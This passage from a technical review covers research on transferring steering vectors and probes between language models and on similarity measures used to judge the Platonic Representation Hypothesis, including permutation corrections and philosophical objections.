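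Transfer between model sizes can also fail almost completely. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved vectors that steer the output language between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2. On the Bulgarian–English task, the 2B model's own vector reached an accuracy of 0.31, while the vector transferred from the 9B model reached 0.01. For Czech and English, the figures were 0.42 and 0.02. Transfer worked better for languages that are more frequent in web text. The 2B and 9B models have the most similar embeddings of any Gemma2 pair, with a correlation of 0.70, so similar embeddings within a family don't guarantee that a vector will transfer.

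Further training may also make steering vectors harder to transfer. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compared models with the same architecture, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama 8B distilled from the reasoning model R1. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the instruction-tuned models did not transfer cleanly to the distilled ones.

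### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) make the most careful comparison across model families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one layer slightly before the middle of each. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted an affine map on the hidden states of 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. The fitting therefore used no data from the two concepts they then tested, truthfulness (with TruthfulQA questions) and sentiment (with Yelp reviews).

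They moved steering vectors and probes. Each steering vector is a difference between average hidden states, as in contrastive activation addition. A probe detects a concept through its inner product with a hidden state, which should be higher for, say, true answers than for false ones. The two need different maps, for the same reason as in the stretched example. A steering vector goes through the map from source to target, and a probe goes through the transpose of the map from target to source.

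Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also does more damage to the model's other behavior. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They measured how much steering shifted the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one, or the odds of positive words relative to negative ones. They scored probes by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

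The table gives each transferred vector's performance as a share of the performance of the target model's own vector. For probes, this counts only performance above chance. The "wrong map" columns are a control in which the steering vector was moved with the map meant for probes.

| Source and target | Truthfulness: probe | Steering | Steering, wrong map | Sentiment: probe | Steering | Steering, wrong map |
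|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because the target models' own probes score nearly perfectly, and near that ceiling a probe can lose much of its separating power with little change in its score. On a scale without the ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine cases. The 12 cases also come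 from only three models, and nine of the cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

The maps could cause some of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on more relevant text might do better.

A transferred vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's sentiment vector, yet they had about 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think that most of the length of Gemma's vector lies in directions that have little to do with sentiment. Comparing the directions of two vectors is therefore much less informative than testing their effects.

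The wrong-map columns are relevant to Emb2Emb. Its matrix is the same kind of map as the one for probes, since unembeddings and probes are both vectors against which one measures a hidden state. Using the wrong map removed a moderate part of the effect between Llama and Qwen, and nearly all of it for vectors from Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not test Emb2Emb, and models from one family may be much closer to rotations of each other. But the control suggests that Emb2Emb's success within the Llama3 and GPT2 families may not extend to other pairs, even if one could handle their different tokenizers.

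A rotation seems to align many models fairly well. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one model's hidden state at a word with another model's, after applying only a rotation and a change of overall scale. For example, replacing a model's state for "Germany" with another model's state for "France" should make it complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris" instead of "Berlin". Across 12 models from eight families, the swap gave the intended answer in a median of 41% of cases, against 55% when the replacement came from the same model. More flexible maps rarely did better. Where a rotation and a scale are enough, the maps for probes and for steering vectors give the same direction, and the shortcut in Emb2Emb loses nothing.

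### The choice of strength and yardstick

One method in Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) had a win rate of 71.0% when Agarwal counted the best positive strength for each pair, but its mean effect at a fixed strength was −0.004, which is practically nothing. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) points out that the best of several noisy results is too high on average, even if none of the strengths works, but doesn't attribute the whole gap to this.

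Testing at a fixed strength can also make transfer look worse than it is, because the strength a vector needs depends on the setting. Pinto steered models with their own vectors, first in ordinary chat and then as agents that use tools. Gemma-3-12B reached half of its maximum effect as an agent at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed more strength as an agent than in chat. If the required strength varies this much within one model, a transferred vector that fails at one strength may still work at another.

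The target model's own vectors are also an inconsistent baseline. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effects of steering vectors vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviours. Random directions can also have some effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards answering "I don't know" and looked at questions the models had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. The models' own vectors raised abstention by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Transferred vectors achieved between 30% and 79% of the effect of the target's own vectors, but a random direction also achieved 30% in Qwen.

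## What shared geometry says about universality and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

### Three claims about what models share

The weakest claim is universality, the idea that different models learn some of the same features or circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation). For instance, researchers have found neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Universality is hard to test in language models, partly because the tools give inconsistent results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many candidate features, recover only some of the same features when they start from different random values. A feature found in only one of two models may therefore exist in both.

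A stronger claim than universality is that a simple map, such as a rotation, turns one model's whole arrangement of vectors into another's. It is stronger because two models could share most of their features but have different angles between those features.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare an image and its caption to the shadows in Plato's cave, because both are projections of the same world, and a capable enough model of either would have to recover that world. They give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Third, deep networks tend towards simple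 solutions, and this tendency should grow with size, leaving fewer solutions to choose from. They acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly measures similarity by neighbour overlap, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that predicted text better also had more overlap with vision models.

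Lee and colleagues mainly provide evidence on the claim about simple maps, and only for token vectors within a model family. They did not compare neurons or circuits, or test whether models from different sources converge as they grow. Models in the same family have so much in common from the start that they could be similar at any size. In Llama3 (at the output) and Gemma2, the largest model is the least similar to the others, though pruning and distillation may have made the smaller ones unusually alike.

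### How model size inflates similarity scores

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing small models with large ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that widely used similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

One cause is width. A popular score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is in effect the cosine similarity between two models' Gram matrices after centring:

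CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (|K₁| |K₂|)

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if the two models' centred similarity matrices are proportional, but its average for unrelated models, the chance level, is above 0. With n inputs and vectors of width d, this level grows roughly with d/n. For unstructured random vectors, it is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated sets of 1,024 vectors would score about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real hidden states vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with d/n. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, which is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

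The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

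(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score s is below τ. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they repeat the whole search after each shuffle, so that the threshold reflects the search too.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions. Correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, based on the best-fitting rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after correction, so the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Video models gave the same contrast between CKA and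 neighbour overlap.

Based on this, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Two models that match in their whole geometry also match in their neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

### Whether the objection affects the token-embedding results

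Lee and colleagues reported no permutation baseline either, but this only slightly weakens the evidence from their global scores. Gröger and colleagues expect measures built on all pairwise distances to have a chance level that depends on width. The Pearson correlation between two tables of cosines avoids this if it leaves out each token's similarity to itself. Shuffling the tokens of one table makes each of its entries equally likely to be paired with any entry of the other, so the expected correlation is 0 at any width. The near-zero scores between the input embeddings of tied and untied Llama3 models fit this, since a measure inflated by width would have given those pairs a positive score too. Lee and colleagues also did not search over layers, because each model has only one embedding matrix and one unembedding matrix.

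The steering tests are more exposed, because they did involve a choice of layers, and an unexplained one.

A permutation test shows whether two models' embedding geometries are more similar than expected by chance, but not what the similarity reflects. If both models placed common tokens in one region and rare ones in another, the correlation would pass the test even if the geometries shared no structure related to meaning.

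### Why the measures disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that the studies reach different conclusions partly because their criteria require different degrees of agreement. They arrange the criteria in a lattice, where one criterion is above another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top. It implies agreement on how the distances rank by size, which implies agreement on neighbours. Huh and colleagues' claim belongs at the top, but most of their evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

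Two models could therefore have identical neighbours and a low CKA if one of them stretched large distances more than small ones. Shi and colleagues found that this hardly happens in practice. When they compared distances in vision and language models, allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only an additional 0.1% or so, or less, of the typical mismatch. The rest of the mismatch comes from real differences in how far apart the models place things.

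They also question the permutation correction. When the score is a maximum over layers, the layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair has the best observed match. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, the correction can remove or reverse a trend. The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models, before and after the correction.

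| Language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend remained positive in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their own results are also fragile, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, and the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap when the hidden states were normalised differently.

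A rising trend also reveals little about how similar the models are. Vision and language models shared a median of 9% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 256 images, but less than 1% in a set of 16,384. The agreement is real, since the overlap was about twice the chance level in the smaller set and about 14 times in the larger one. But in a dense set of images, the two kinds of model mostly disagree about which ones are closest.

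### Comparing how hidden states affect the output

Most of these studies compare models' hidden states, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares how those states affect the output. It uses the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had developed to study single models.

Suppose an experimenter nudges the hidden state at some layer. The later layers transform the nudge, and the final hidden state moves. For small nudges, a matrix J, the Jacobian, describes this movement. Murphy and Brostow average it over many texts and positions, and then compute a vector for each token t:

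v[t] = Jᵀ U[t]

This is the direction in which a small nudge raises the token's score the most, at that position or later. If the later layers changed nothing, J would be the identity matrix and v[t] would be the unembedding. The Jacobian lens therefore includes, at least for small nudges, the effect of the later layers that Emb2Emb ignores.

They computed these vectors for 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Because the models use different tokenizers, they chose 1,456 English words that are single tokens in all of them. They compared only models from different families, at fixed relative depths, using a version of CKA that averages 0 for unrelated models. These choices avoid both kinds of inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe.

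The unembeddings alone scored 0.64. This result extends Lee and colleagues' main finding beyond single families, though the numbers aren't comparable, since the measure is different and the sample is whole words rather than random tokens. The Jacobian-lens vectors scored 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. To see how much of the 0.78 comes from the unembeddings, Murphy and Brostow replaced the layers of ten models with random ones and kept the trained unembeddings. The score fell to 0.57, so the trained layers account for a substantial part of the agreement.

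Agreement in late layers also rose with model size, by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. But most of the rise came below about 1 billion parameters, and agreement levelled off in larger models. This is weaker than the steady convergence the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

They next tested whether a rotation is enough to transfer steering. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they looked at the side effects on 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlation between the side effects of the transferred vector and those of the target model's own vector of the same kind.

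| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between Jacobian-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map between Jacobian-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between unembeddings | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation recovered 92% of what the best linear map achieved. The map between unembeddings, which is close to what Emb2Emb uses, did worse. In a separate test at 20% to 33% of the model's depth, it reached 0.44 to 0.48, while the Jacobian-lens map reached 0.85 to 0.86. Lee and colleagues added their vectors to the 8B model at layers 10 to 15 of 32, close to the range where the unembedding map did poorly.

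These correlations compare two vectors within the same target model. When Murphy and Brostow steered models from different families, each with its own Jacobian-lens vector, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45. The models are therefore only roughly rotations of one another. In another test, a rotation fitted on the hidden states of words was used to transfer vectors for seven personality traits between instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the target's own vectors, which is similar to the steering results of Sadeghi and Becker.

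### Transfer to models that never saw text

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts agreement across types of data. Murphy and Brostow tested this with 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without seeing any text. They fitted a rotation on some category names and tested it on others. Vectors transferred from a language model to a classifier raised the score of the intended category in all 437 pairs of models, and so did vectors transferred the other way.

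The effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and 20% in the opposite direction. About two thirds of the increase went to closely related categories, so most of what transferred was a general region of meaning. The best linear map did little better than the rotation. Image models trained without labels and then fitted with a simple classifier agreed with language models less than versions with random layers did. This agreement may therefore depend on training towards named categories, which people chose and which already reflect how language divides the world.

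Transfer worked much better into Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. In 87% of tests, a vector from a language model made it report a different object in a photograph. But Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so this doesn't show that vision and language converge on their own.

### Shared reality or shared text

Two language models could also have similar geometry simply because they were trained on similar text. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) supports this explanation with a theory that derives the angles between word vectors from the training text, without reference to the world the text describes. The theory also predicts that models learn the broadest distinctions first, such as the one between animals and plants.

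However, it makes the strong assumptions that the vector for each context can be adjusted freely and that the model's width is at least as large as its vocabulary. A real model has to compute the vector from the context, and Llama3-8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether simple word co-occurrence statistics explain the shared geometry. They measured how often words occur together in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and added GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector built from similar counts. They then removed the part of each model's similarity table that these could predict. Agreement between models in late layers fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Rotated GloVe vectors changed the object that Qwen3-VL reported in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for the Jacobian-lens vectors.

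This rules out simple word co-occurrence as the main cause, but not text statistics in general. Language models learn from far more text than this and predict each word from a long context, so the remaining 0.72 could reflect patterns in text that pairwise counts miss.

The two explanations may be compatible, because the world shapes the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and they prove that this symmetry produces the circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle persists even without sentences that mention two months together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, presumably the time of year, that also affects how the months occur with many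 other words. The circle therefore comes from patterns in text that the seasons produce.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* how a common source can make models similar even without shared words. They generated two artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different vocabularies and low-level grammar. Transformers trained separately on the two languages had similar hidden states for sentences that were translations of each other. The similarity was greatest in the middle layers, which encode the abstract levels of the grammar, and low near the input and output.

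By this account, token embeddings are a poor place to look for Platonic convergence, because models trained on different kinds of data should differ most there. The text and vocabulary that models in a family share better explain the similarity Lee and colleagues found in these embeddings.

### Similarity and meaning

Even perfect agreement between models would not establish what their vectors represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but sometimes also when a horse is present in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. Two models with the same geometry could share this ambiguity, so comparing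 them doesn't resolve it.

Landau and Keren accept that models may converge on similar, useful structures, but they object to treating this as evidence that models are uncovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues invite that reading when they relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories approach the truth. The objection is much weaker if we read the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim about a shared statistical model of whatever produces the data.

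Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that what a state represents depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what representations do inside a model. Steering experiments provide some evidence of this by showing how later layers respond to a vector. But when a vector for one category also raises the scores of closely related categories, as in the image classifiers, its effects alone don't show whether it represents that category or the whole group.
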